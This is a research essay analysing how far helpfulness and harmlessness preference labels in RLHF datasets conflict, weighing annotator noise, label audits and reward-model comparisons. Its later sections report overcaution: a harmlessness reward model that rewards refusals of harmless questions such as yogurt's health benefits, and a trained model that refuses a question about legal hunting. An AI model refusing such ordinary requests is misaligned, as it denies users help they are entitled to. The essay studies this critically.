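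The choice also affects one of their measures of success, a model's score on its weakest attribute. Complexity is the weakest attribute in all nine HelpSteer answers they print for comparison, so a model could score higher on this measure by using harder vocabulary.

The NVIDIA teams have not treated verbosity consistently either. In the original HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues recorded it partly to stop models from mistaking length for helpfulness, and partly to let users choose how much detail they get, since executives and engineers may want different amounts. Turning up the verbosity setting lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters. Yet in most of their experiments they set verbosity to its maximum, along with correctness and coherence, as if more verbosity were always better.

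For the direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues told annotators to penalise unnecessary verbosity and to prefer the shorter of two equally good answers. In one of their examples, about photosynthesis, the longer answer is still slightly better, partly because it gives more facts. In the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, Wang and colleagues instead explain that verbosity should usually not affect the ranking directly, because padding already lowers coherence and missing information already lowers correctness. If they are right, a researcher who adds verbosity as a separate goal penalises missing information twice and rewards padding.

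Length can still matter to a particular user. Someone reading on a small screen or paying by the word may want a short answer even if it leaves out some useful detail. That is a trade-off, but its direction depends on the user. Preferences about complexity also vary, since a beginner and an expert want different explanations of gravity. A conflict rate that assumes the same direction for every prompt cannot capture these differences.

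When judging harmlessness, the safer answer is always the better one, though annotators may disagree about which answer is safer. The 53.83% therefore doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of which direction counts as better, unlike the 57% for length.

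## How much disagreement would label noise alone produce?

Even if the more helpful answer were always the safer one, careless annotators would often mark one answer as more helpful and the other as safer. Annotator agreement rates roughly indicate how often this would happen, and therefore how much of the 53.83% could be label noise.

### How often annotators agree

In the larger BeaverTails release, an average of 3.34 crowdworkers annotated each answer. Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers agreed on the more helpful answer 62.39% of the time and on the more harmless one 60.91% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Crowdworkers agreed much more often, 81.68% of the time, on whether a single answer was safe.

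Dai and colleagues report somewhat higher agreement when annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When annotators gave one overall verdict on answers from the same round, agreement was only 61.65%. This drop is weak evidence of real trade-offs. If the safer answer were always the more helpful one, an overall verdict should be no harder to give than either separate verdict. The drop would fit a dataset in which the two standards conflict on about a third of pairs and annotators split evenly over those pairs. But the overall question is also vaguer, which alone could lower agreement.

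Ji and colleagues report much higher agreement for PKU-SafeRLHF, but they compared five kinds of checker: GPT-4, crowdworkers, the quality control team, the project manager and the researchers. Agreement ranged from 82.3% between crowdworkers and GPT-4 to 88.2% between the project manager and the researchers. They give no figure for agreement between two crowdworkers, and don't specify whether the comparison covers preferences, safety labels or both. Annotators had also seen GPT-4's suggested labels, which probably raised agreement. Batches went back for relabelling if GPT-4 passed less than 80% of a sample, so the process selected for agreement.

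Agreement with an inspector can be much higher than agreement between annotators. During the BeaverTails project, the researchers' agreement with the batches they inspected rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. With only two possible labels, two annotators who each match the researchers on 90% of pairs must match each other on at least 80%. The crowdworkers matched each other on only about 62% of preferences, so the inspections must have measured something different. The inspectors may have approved any label they found defensible, and their samples may have included many safety labels, which are more consistent. The PKU-SafeRLHF figures could be high for the same reasons.

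### From agreement to a conflict rate

A simple model can turn agreement into an expected conflict rate. Suppose every pair has a true label on each standard, meaning the label that most qualified annotators would give. An annotator gives the true label with probability p, and errors are independent and equally likely to favour either answer. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

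a = p² + (1 − p)²

which rearranges to 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)². For BeaverTails, this gives an accuracy of 74.9% on helpfulness and 73.4% on harmlessness.

Now let t be the true conflict rate and c the observed one. Let d be the probability that exactly one of a pair's two labels is wrong. Such an error creates a conflict where the true labels agree, and hides one where they conflict. Two errors on the same pair cancel out. The observed rate is therefore

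c = t(1 − d) + (1 − t)d

which is the same as 1 − 2c = (1 − 2t)(1 − 2d). Since the errors are independent, 1 − 2d = (2p_h − 1)(2p_s − 1), where h stands for helpfulness and s for safety. Replacing the accuracies with the agreement rates gives

1 − 2c = (1 − 2t) × √((2a_h − 1)(2a_s − 1))

With the BeaverTails figures, the square root is 0.233. If the two goals never clashed, t would be 0 and the observed conflict rate would still be about 38%. The rate would be that high because the helpfulness and harmlessness labels would then be two noisy answers to the same question, so they should differ about as often as two annotators do.

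| Agreement figures used | Conflict rate from noise alone | True rate implied by an observed 53.83% |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (62.39% and 60.91%) | 38.4% | 66.5% |
| Safe RLHF (69.00% and 66.53%) | 32.3% | 60.8% |
| 85% on both, as between the PKU-SafeRLHF checkers | 15.0% | 55.5% |

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any one dataset, because the 53.83% from Li and colleagues and the agreement figures come from different samples. The model also assumes that each label comes from one annotator. If each label were the majority vote of three BeaverTails annotators, noise alone would produce a conflict rate of about 28%, and the implied true rate would be about 59%.

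Reward model accuracy offers a rough check on the inputs. Under this model of label noise, even a perfect judge of helpfulness would match a new annotator's label only as often as that annotator is right. That limit is 74.9% for the larger BeaverTails release, yet a reward model that Ji and colleagues trained on the smaller release matched 78.13% of held-out labels. The agreement figures from Safe RLHF give a limit of 80.8%, which fits this result better. The labels in the smaller release may have been more consistent. The test may also have been too easy, because each annotator ranked several answers to a prompt. If the training data include A beating B and B beating C, the model can predict that A beats C in the test.

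### Why a rate near 50% is hard to interpret

Under the model, noise moves every conflict rate towards 50%, but never past it.

| True conflict rate | Observed rate, BeaverTails agreement | Observed rate, Safe RLHF agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 32% |
| 20% | 43% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 57% | 61% |
| 100% | 62% | 68% |

An observed disagreement rate of 50% is the least informative result because it is compatible with every level of noise. Small differences near 50% matter a great deal but are hard to measure. With the BeaverTails figures, a difference of one percentage point in the observed rate corresponds to a difference of more than four points in the true rate.

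Independent noise cannot produce a disagreement rate clearly above 50%, so such a rate needs a systematic cause. The 53.83% rate is only a little above 50%, but the excess is larger than the margin of error. Some pairs must therefore have labels that reliably favour different answers, though a trade-off is only one possible reason.

The model also helps explain the much lower conflict rate of 2.5% that Liu and Yan found in PKU-SafeRLHF. Even if annotators agreed 88.2% of the time on both standards, independent noise alone would make the two labels conflict on about 12% of pairs in a direct comparison. This gap supports the explanation that Liu and Yan's count treats many ties as agreement.

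### When some pairs are harder than others

Annotators are more accurate on some pairs than others. It is easy to judge which response is safer when one refuses and the other gives detailed instructions for a crime, but hard when both give similar instructions. This variation affects how much disagreement noise alone would produce, because a conflict depends on both labels for the same pair.

Suppose that on half the pairs, annotators are always right about helpfulness but guess about safety, and that on the other half they do the reverse. They would agree with each other 75% of the time on each standard, and the formula would predict a conflict rate of 25% from noise alone. But every pair has one random label, so the actual rate would be 50%. If the same pairs were hard on both standards, the rate would be 25%, as predicted. So for given agreement rates, differences in difficulty can only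 raise the conflict rate from noise alone, up to a maximum of 50%, and the 38% for BeaverTails is a minimum in this respect.

The estimate of 66.5% depends heavily on the assumption that all pairs are equally hard to judge. If difficulty varies, very different true conflict rates are compatible with the BeaverTails agreement rates and the observed 53.83%. At one extreme, the labels could reliably conflict on only 8% of pairs, with at least one label a coin toss on the rest. Half of the rest would then conflict by chance, for a total of about 54%. At the other extreme, every pair could be a true conflict, with few pairs easy to judge on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

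The BeaverTails figures are weak evidence that difficulty varies between pairs. Annotators had to rank safe answers above unsafe ones, so two annotators who saw the same safety labels should nearly always agree when one answer is safe and the other is not. If 20% of pairs are of this kind, the overall agreement of 60.91% implies agreement of only about 51% on the rest, barely better than guessing. Such pairs may be rarer, or the annotators may have seen different safety labels. But if annotators really were close to guessing when both answers had the same safety label, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels would conflict on about half of those pairs, whatever the true rate of conflict.

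Annotators differ from one another too. *RE-PO* (2025), which describes a training method that estimates how reliable each annotator is, reports results for MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators. Most came out as highly reliable, but a sizeable minority did not. (An annotator with unusual tastes could also look unreliable by this measure.)

Noise alone would produce a slightly lower conflict rate if some annotators are more careful than others and the careful ones are careful about both labels. Suppose four in five annotators are right 80% of the time on each standard and the rest guess. Two annotators would then agree on a label about 62% of the time, much as in BeaverTails, and the formula would give a conflict rate of 38.5%. But if the same person gives both labels, the rate would be 35.6%.

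### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise weakens correlations in the same way that it moves conflict rates towards 50%. The standard correction divides the observed correlation r by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that is not noise. The formula for conflict rates is a special case. If each label is +1 when answer A wins and −1 when B wins, and each answer wins half the time, the correlation between the two labels is 1 − 2c and their reliabilities are 2a_h − 1 and 2a_s − 1.

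Wang and colleagues report agreement on the HelpSteer2 scores as a weighted Cohen's kappa, which can serve as an estimate of reliability. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The weighted version penalises large differences in score more than small ones. For two equally common labels, kappa equals 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate, so the BeaverTails agreement rates correspond to kappas of about 0.25 and 0.22.

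| Attribute | Kappa at first | Kappa in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | | |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 | 1.19 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 | 0.86 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 | 0.31 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 | 0.09 |

Correcting for noise with the final kappas raises the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness only to 0.09, which lowers the conflict rate from 48% to about 47%. Even the initial kappas would raise the correlation only to 0.15. If Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation from the average of three annotators' scores, which is more reliable than a single score, the corrected value of 0.09 would fall to about 0.07. Noise therefore does not explain why verbosity and helpfulness are so weakly related.

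The final kappas probably overstate how well a new annotator would agree with the existing ones. Part of the improvement came from clearer guidelines, but Wang and colleagues also used up to five annotators per answer and kept the three who agreed most. Their vendor removed annotations from people who consistently disagreed with others, and the researchers dropped about 10% of samples whose helpfulness scores were too far apart. In all, about half of the annotations never reached the final dataset.

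*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports much lower agreement on which of two answers is better, with kappas of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. Most of the prompts are ordinary requests from real users. Low agreement therefore also occurs when requests are harmless and when the judgements aren't about safety.

The corrected correlation for correctness exceeds 1, which is impossible. Using the average of three annotators' scores lowers it only to about 1.03. At least one assumption behind the correction must be wrong, most likely the assumption that errors in the two scores are independent, since the same annotators gave both.

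### One annotator, two labels

MultiPref offers more direct evidence that an annotator's judgements depend on one another. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of the dataset's 10,461 pairs of answers. Each annotator gave an overall preference and separate verdicts on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, used these verdicts to predict each annotator's overall preference. Their rule picks an answer if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When they applied the rule to an annotator's own verdicts, its pick contradicted that annotator's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of the other annotators' verdicts instead, the rate was 28.8%. Using a single other annotator's verdicts raised disagreement by a similar amount, so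 averaging did not cause the increase.

Some of this consistency is expected, since an overall preference should follow from the separate verdicts, while helpfulness and harmlessness labels have no such link. Still, the result shows how much better one person's judgements fit together than judgements from different people. Part of the difference may come from taste rather than error, but both count as label noise.

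If the same person gives both labels, noise alone could produce a conflict rate far from 38%. With the BeaverTails accuracies and no true conflicts, the rate would be 52% if the two errors never coincided, but only 1.5% if they coincided as often as possible, because an annotator who was wrong on both standards would still favour the same answer on each.

An annotator who simply likes one answer may favour it on both standards. This would hide true conflicts as well as prevent false ones, so the observed 53.83% would be too low. But an annotator who expects the goals to clash may assume that the more helpful answer is the more dangerous one. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines warn about such clashes, which could encourage this assumption.

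The second habit could explain a rate above 50% without any trade-off. If annotators reason this way on 8% of pairs, so that the labels always conflict there, and the labels conflict on half of the remaining pairs, the total conflict rate would be 54%. One way to test for both habits is to take the helpfulness label from one annotator and the harmlessness label from another, and see whether the conflict rate changes.

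### Errors in one direction

The 50% limit also depends on errors being equally likely to favour either answer. If they aren't, they can move the observed rate past 50%. Suppose the more helpful answer is truly less safe in 60% of pairs, but annotators miss this in a quarter of those pairs. If they make no other mistakes, the observed rate is 45%. If instead the more helpful answer is truly less safe in 40% of pairs, and annotators wrongly judge it less safe in a quarter of the others, the observed rate is 55%.

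Agreement figures cannot rule this out, because annotators who make the same mistake agree with one another. For example, they might all assume that a longer answer to a harmful question is both more helpful and more dangerous. Their helpfulness and harmlessness labels would then consistently conflict, even on pairs where the extra length adds neither useful nor dangerous information.

Selecting annotators for their agreement with the researchers makes shared errors more likely. For BeaverTails, about 70 of roughly 200 candidates passed a test that required at least 90% agreement with the researchers' own answers. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may also have narrowed the range of preferences in the data. A wrong safety label can also lead to a wrong ranking, because all annotators who accept the label must rank the answers to match it. They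 will then agree on the wrong order, and only rechecking the answers themselves would reveal the mistake.

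## What do rechecked labels reveal about annotator error?

Agreement rates show how often annotators differ, but finding wrong labels requires rereading the answers. Three teams have done this since 2024, two of them with language models as judges. They found many preferred answers that are unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, however, very few pairs seem to have the unsafe answer ranked above the safe one. The audits barely test close comparisons, where errors are most likely.

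### Unsafe answers that are still the safer ones

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained models on easy examples first and harder ones later. They needed pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, so they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge the safety of both answers in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF. The model's instructions covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment.

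In these PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, the "chosen" answer is the one that annotators ranked safer, and the other is "rejected". GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe and 2.1% of the rejected answers safe. Kumar and colleagues kept only the 16.0% of pairs in which it judged the chosen answer safe and the rejected one unsafe.

The chosen answer is safe in 17.8% of pairs. In 16.0% of pairs, the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe, so both are safe in 1.8%. The rejected answer is safe in 2.1% of pairs, so it is the only safe answer in about 0.3%.

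| GPT-4o-mini's verdicts | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The PKU-SafeRLHF labels record only which of two answers is safer, so an annotator who picks the less dangerous of two sets of bomb instructions has made no mistake. Kumar and colleagues call the labels "effectively inverted" because the chosen answer is so often harmful. The 82.2% figure matters to anyone training a model to imitate the chosen answers, but it is almost no evidence of annotator error.

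Only the last row of the table suggests that annotators got the order wrong. It contains about 140 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, or 2% of those with exactly one safe answer. Reversing all their harmlessness labels would change the conflict rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The one example that Kumar and colleagues print does look like a mistake. The user asks how to hide a license plate so they can steal gas. The chosen answer gives muddled advice about hiding the plate in the trunk. The rejected answer only asks, "Well, is there anything that would actually help?" That reply is useless, but it doesn't seem more dangerous than the chosen one.

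The 2% error rate is reassuring only for the easiest comparisons. A yes-or-no verdict on each answer cannot show which of two unsafe answers is safer, so the audit leaves the order unchecked in more than four-fifths of the pairs. The judge is also not fully independent of the labels, because annotators had seen recommendations from GPT-4, an earlier model from the judge's developer.

### Rereading HH-RLHF by hand

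Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, did their audit by hand. They read about 4,200 conversations, a random tenth of those that crowdworkers had preferred in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and sorted them into three categories:

- In 11.8%, the chatbot refused or explained why the request was harmful ("acceptable").
- In 44.5%, it failed to answer, for instance by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the question ("unhelpful").
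- In 43.7%, it gave a harmful answer ("harmful").

The team calls the harmful cases an "illusion of choice", since the crowdworkers could only choose between a harmful reply and a worse one. As in PKU-SafeRLHF, these cases show how poor the available answers were. The team categorised only the preferred conversations and did not recheck the comparisons, so the results don't show how often crowdworkers picked the wrong reply.

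The audit's consistency check gives better evidence about label noise. When the team labelled 400 conversations a second time, the totals barely changed, with 184 unhelpful conversations in one round and 183 in the other. But Cohen's kappa was only 0.50, which implies that about 30% of the conversations changed category. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the totals are more trustworthy than the individual labels. Errors cancel out less in a conflict rate, because mistakes in either direction can create conflicts.

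Some of these differences are matters of opinion. In one conversation, the chatbot says it would prefer the Black Lives Matter movement to be less confrontational, which one annotator called harmful and another called acceptable. The original crowdworkers had even less guidance, because Anthropic deliberately left harm undefined to get more varied conversations. Some tried to provoke the chatbot with questions about alphabet soup, and others asked about violent crimes.

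HH-RLHF also has a higher share of apparent reversals than PKU-SafeRLHF. Among its pairs with exactly one safe answer, GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen answer to be the unsafe one about 19% of the time. Kumar and colleagues explain that "rejected" in HH-RLHF means less helpful, not less safe. This is true of the helpfulness part, so a harmful chosen answer there need not be a mistake.

But this explanation probably doesn't fit their example. The user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the reply "Sure, what's your question?" is labeled as better than a polite refusal. Chehbouni and colleagues list the same question among the prompts from the harmlessness part of the dataset. If the pair comes from there, a crowdworker judged the refusal more harmful, which looks like a plain error.

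### Close calls without a tie option

Neither audit rechecked the pairs where annotators have the least basis for choosing. PKU-SafeRLHF usually requires annotators to name a safer answer, even when both answers have the same severity level. That rule is reasonable when the level is broad. "Moderate harm" includes both street-level drug dealing and violence that kills someone, so two moderate answers can differ a great deal. But when two answers are about equally dangerous, the label is close to random.

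Random labeling on harmlessness alone could produce many conflicts. Suppose the harmlessness label were random in half of the pairs where GPT-4o-mini found both answers unsafe, with that half making up 41% of all pairs. The random labels would disagree with the helpfulness labels about half the time, which would account for about 20 percentage points of the conflict rate.

The guidelines also leave much to the annotator's judgement. Annotators should consider an answer's later consequences but avoid "excessive extrapolation", and they may leave out a harm category if the others are much more serious. Several categories overlap, and Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between "economic crime" and "white-collar crime". These category labels don't rank the answers, but an arbitrary choice at this stage could still influence the later comparison.

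The guidelines contradict themselves in at least one place. They define minor harm as "not violating the law", but they also include a worked example that suggests luring a schoolmate into an alley and beating him with an iron rod, and they classify it as minor harm because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening. Annotators who follow the definition will consistently assign a different severity level from those who follow the example.

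A classifier trained on the labels gives some indication of where they are least consistent. It matched the safe-or-unsafe label 93% of the time. It recognised 85% of the answers labelled moderate harm and 64% of those labelled severe, but only 47% of those labelled minor. That last figure may be low because minor harm is rarer in the training data, but Ji and colleagues partly attribute the classifier's mistakes on the harm categories to annotator bias and overlap between the categories.

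Quality control would not necessarily catch labels that annotators guessed. After GPT-4's inspection, a human team checked a tenth of each batch and researchers checked another 5–10%. Both checks required about 85% agreement with the labels. A batch could therefore pass even if 15% of the sampled labels looked wrong, and those errors could all be on close calls.

### Slips, misreadings and differences of opinion

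Annotators can disagree for at least three reasons. A slip is a random mistake, such as a misclick, a careless reading or a guess on a close call. A misreading is a consistent mistake about what the guidelines ask, for example treating every mention of a crime as unsafe. The third is a difference of opinion between people who understand the task and read both answers carefully. Asking the question again would help to separate them:

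| Reason | Same annotator labels the pair again | Another annotator labels the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Label may change | Label may differ |
| Misreading | Label stays the same | Label stays the same if both misread the guidelines |
| Difference of opinion | Label stays the same | Label may differ |

The model behind the 38% estimate treats noise as independent, which is true only of slips. A misreading that all annotators share doesn't count as label noise, because new annotators would repeat it.

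Differences of opinion lower agreement between annotators, but their effect on conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness labels depends on whether the same person gives both. Suppose one of two refusals includes a stern warning. Half the annotators think the warning makes the answer both safer and more helpful, while the other half find it preachy and prefer the other answer on both standards. The two labels never conflict if one person gives both, but they conflict half the time if two people chosen at random give one each. Annotator agreement on each standard is 50% in both cases.

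*Diverging Preferences* is the most detailed attempt to explain why annotators disagree. The researchers obtained individual annotators' labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including HelpSteer2 labels that the published dataset leaves out. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

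Three of the researchers then read 50 new diverging pairs from each dataset and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Verbosity was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. An unclear prompt was a cause in 20% and 22%, respectively. For example, when a user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other displays a command prompt. Safety refusals were a cause in 16% of the MultiPref pairs and none of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators disagreed even when both answers were refusals.

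Factual or other errors in an answer were a cause in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. This category probably contains most of the annotators' mistakes that the researchers could recognise, because one annotator may have noticed an error that another missed. But two annotators can also notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters.

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error. That is plausible for the pairs they studied, but their definition leaves out pairs on which every annotator saw a tie or had only a slight preference. Annotators are most likely to choose at random on those pairs, so the result doesn't show that errors are rare in a whole dataset. The causes are also the researchers' own interpretation. Almost any two answers differ in length, and an annotator who misread one would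 leave the same label as an annotator who disliked its length.

Having annotators relabel their own pairs would be a better test. If someone reverses their own label a month later, the cause is more likely a slip than a difference of opinion. Neither the three audits nor *Diverging Preferences* included such relabeling. The best available evidence is the earlier MultiPref result that annotators' overall preferences fit their own separate verdicts far better than other people's. This suggests that many disagreements come from stable differences between people, although one careless reading could also affect all of a person's verdicts on a pair.

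### Can a model check human labels?

A model used as an auditor also makes mistakes, and its labels reflect its own standard of safety. Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 answers to prompts from other safety benchmarks, 100 it had labelled safe and 100 unsafe. Two of the researchers labelled the answers without seeing the model's labels, then resolved their disagreements. The model's labels matched the human labels on 186 answers. In 13 of the 14 mismatches, the model had labelled an answer safe that the researchers labelled unsafe.

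An "unsafe" verdict was therefore wrong about 1% of the time and a "safe" verdict about 13% of the time. If the same rates held for PKU-SafeRLHF, the 82.2% would be well founded, but about 900 of the 6,962 pairs that survived the filter would have an unsafe chosen answer. The 140 apparent reversals would be the least certain result. Nearly all rejected answers in the file are unsafe, so there would be that many false reversals if the judge mislabeled just one in 250 of them as safe.

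Different judges also apply different standards. On the same 200 answers with the same instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched 91% of the human labels, while Claude Sonnet 5, from a more capable line of models, matched 82%. Sonnet probably understood the answers at least as well as Haiku but applied a different standard.

GPT-4o-mini was more lenient than the researchers but may have been stricter than the PKU-SafeRLHF annotators. It rated both answers unsafe in about 35,600 of the 43,452 pairs it judged. The annotators labeled both answers unsafe in only 32,656 of the 73,907 pairs in the full release. If the judged pairs came from that release, the model called at least some answers unsafe that the annotators had called safe.

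*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the auditor's standard explicit. Its system retrieves passages from written safety policies. One copy of a model then argues that an answer is dangerous, another defends it, and a third scores the threat from 2 to 6, with 5 or 6 meaning "unsafe". The paper reports "multiple instances" in which the system correctly flagged content that human annotators had missed, but the main text gives no rate.

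CourtGuard's two main examples come from JailJudge, a dataset for testing whether judges can spot harmful answers, rather than from PKU-SafeRLHF. In the first, the chatbot recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. The dataset labels this safe, but CourtGuard changes the label to unsafe because the policy forbids misleading information that could harm the public. In the second, the chatbot offers to write fake news that causes panic. CourtGuard changes this label too, although the printed excerpt doesn't include any fake news.

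Both changes are defensible, but neither shows that an annotator made a mistake. The BeaverTails annotators and researchers had also disagreed about how much factual errors should count, and an annotator could reasonably treat an offer of help as less serious than the help itself. The verdicts also depend partly on the chosen policy. When Suleymanov and colleagues added OpenAI's usage policies to a policy from the industry group MLCommons, one version of the system matched 88.7% of the JailJudge labels, up from 84.0%. They acknowledge that a system that follows a policy exactly is only as good as the policy.

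In samples of 180 items, CourtGuard matched 89–92% of the existing labels in PKU-SafeRLHF but only 59–75% in BeaverTails. The lower match in BeaverTails is weak evidence that its human labels are wrong, because other automated judges matched anywhere from 18% to 80% of the same labels, and judges that differ so much cannot all be right.

Kumar and colleagues also suspect that BeaverTails is noisier. After training on its pairs of safe and unsafe answers, their models gave the safe answer the higher probability in only about 63% of test pairs, compared with about 89% for their filtered dataset. Noise in the safety labels is unlikely to explain most of this gap. At the agreement rate for those labels, a majority vote of three annotators would be wrong only about 3% of the time if their errors were independent. Answer length may also have contributed, because longer answers tend to have lower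 probabilities, safe or not.

Model judges are least useful where people hold different opinions, because they tend to give a firm verdict anyway. In *Diverging Preferences*, a model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged, about as often as when they agreed (73.1%). When annotators were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. An audit that used this judge would mark many annotators who preferred the refusal as wrong.

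A small difference in reward-model scores is not a reliable sign of disagreement either. The researchers tested whether score differences could separate pairs on which annotators diverged strongly from pairs on which they agreed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Models trained to predict the whole spread of annotators' verdicts did somewhat better, at 0.58 to 0.65. The conflicts that Vu and colleagues call uninformative because the scores are close may therefore include pairs on which people would agree, and people may disagree on some pairs with large score differences.

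## Do the disagreements follow a pattern that noise could not produce?

Random errors such as misclicks don't depend on the text of the two answers, so a model given only the text cannot predict them. Researchers can therefore look for systematic conflict without going back to the annotators. They train one reward model on helpfulness labels and another on harmlessness labels, then have both compare pairs of answers that neither has seen. If the two models score different answers higher well over half the time, random errors in the labels cannot be the reason.

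The same logic applies when researchers test a model trained on one standard against human labels for the other. Random errors in those labels move the match rate towards 50% but never past it, so a rate well below 50% means the model tends to favour the answer that is worse by the other standard.

Predictable conflicts are not always trade-offs, however, because a model will also learn any mistake that annotators share.

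A reward model's failure to predict labels on pairs where two qualities conflict does not prove that those labels are noise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, trained reward models on UltraFeedback pairs. They used a formula to calculate the labels from each answer's scores for truthfulness and instruction following, so no annotator could mislabel a pair. In one version of the training data, the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole. Models trained on this version matched 67.8% of the labels on new pairs of the same kind, but only 59.7% on pairs where the two qualities favoured different answers. When two qualities usually rise together, few training pairs show which one matters more.

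### Two reward models compare fresh answers

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured how often pairs of reward models agree. Their main subject is a training method that lets users set the balance between goals in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." To check how far the goals conflict, they had a model answer test prompts before optimising it for any of the goals, and two reward models scored the answers.

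| Prompts | Standards | Pairs that both models order the same way | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Reddit posts | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
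| Reddit posts | Summary quality (another reward model) and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

The helpfulness and harmlessness models order about 74% of pairs in opposite ways, far more than the 50% expected if their scores were unrelated.

In summarization, the two standards are stating a post's main point briefly and adding nothing that the post doesn't contain. Agreement is much closer to 50%, and Lee and colleagues describe these scores as nearly independent. But agreement is still six points below 50%, too large a gap to be sampling error with about 2,000 test posts, so the two standards are mildly opposed here too. This opposition had little effect on training. With the second summary model, their method produced nearly identical summaries whatever balance the prompt asked for. Even training a separate model for each balance changed the results only slightly.

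Label noise could explain most of the gap between the 74% conflict rate from reward models and the 53.83% that Li and colleagues found in dataset labels. Reward models give the same score every time, while human labels are noisy. If 74% of pairs truly conflicted, the noise model from earlier would predict an observed rate of about 56% at the BeaverTails level of agreement and 59% at the Safe RLHF level.

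### Reasons to doubt the 74%

The 74% is probably not a conflict rate for preference pairs, because the two answers in each comparison seem to answer different prompts. Lee and colleagues averaged agreement over the different balances in the prompt. If the model wrote one answer per prompt at each balance, any two answers at the same balance answer different prompts.

The figures fit this reading. If the scores follow a bell curve and both measures come from the same pool of answers, 26.0% agreement implies a rank correlation of −0.67. The reported value is −0.652. In the other five rows, the implied and reported values are at least as close.

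Comparing answers to different prompts can produce disagreements that don't reflect a trade-off. Suppose one user asks for a bread recipe and gets it, while another asks how to build a bomb and gets a refusal. The helpfulness model may score the recipe higher, and the harmlessness model may score the refusal higher. This counts as a disagreement, but a developer doesn't have to choose between the two answers.

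The scores are also not designed for comparing answers to different prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that preference labels only determine the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to one prompt would fit the labels equally well, but could change how those answers rank against answers to other prompts.

Lee and colleagues found a quirk in the harmlessness model too. It rewards refusals even when the question is harmless, such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" Another harmlessness model, which they had not used in training, penalised the same refusals. They consider BeaverTails the cleaner test because its prompts are harmful and refusing is correct. But one of their BeaverTails examples asks which animals someone can hunt for fun, and hunting for fun is legal in many places. Their trained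 model refused to answer that question when they set the balance entirely to harmlessness.

Agreement is almost identical on the two datasets, even though HH-RLHF includes many ordinary requests. If the opposition came mainly from dangerous requests, it should be weaker on HH-RLHF. Most likely, one model favours refusals and the other favours full answers, whatever the user asked.

The results for humour support the same conclusion. The humour model rewards short, casual replies, while the helpfulness model rewards long, detailed ones. They disagree on more than 60% of pairs, but this does little to show that an answer cannot be both funny and useful.

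### Worse than chance in 2022

Anthropic made the first measurements of this kind. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the data that became HH-RLHF and trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on different mixtures of it. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons, and the mixtures ranged from all helpfulness labels to all harmlessness labels in steps of 10%.

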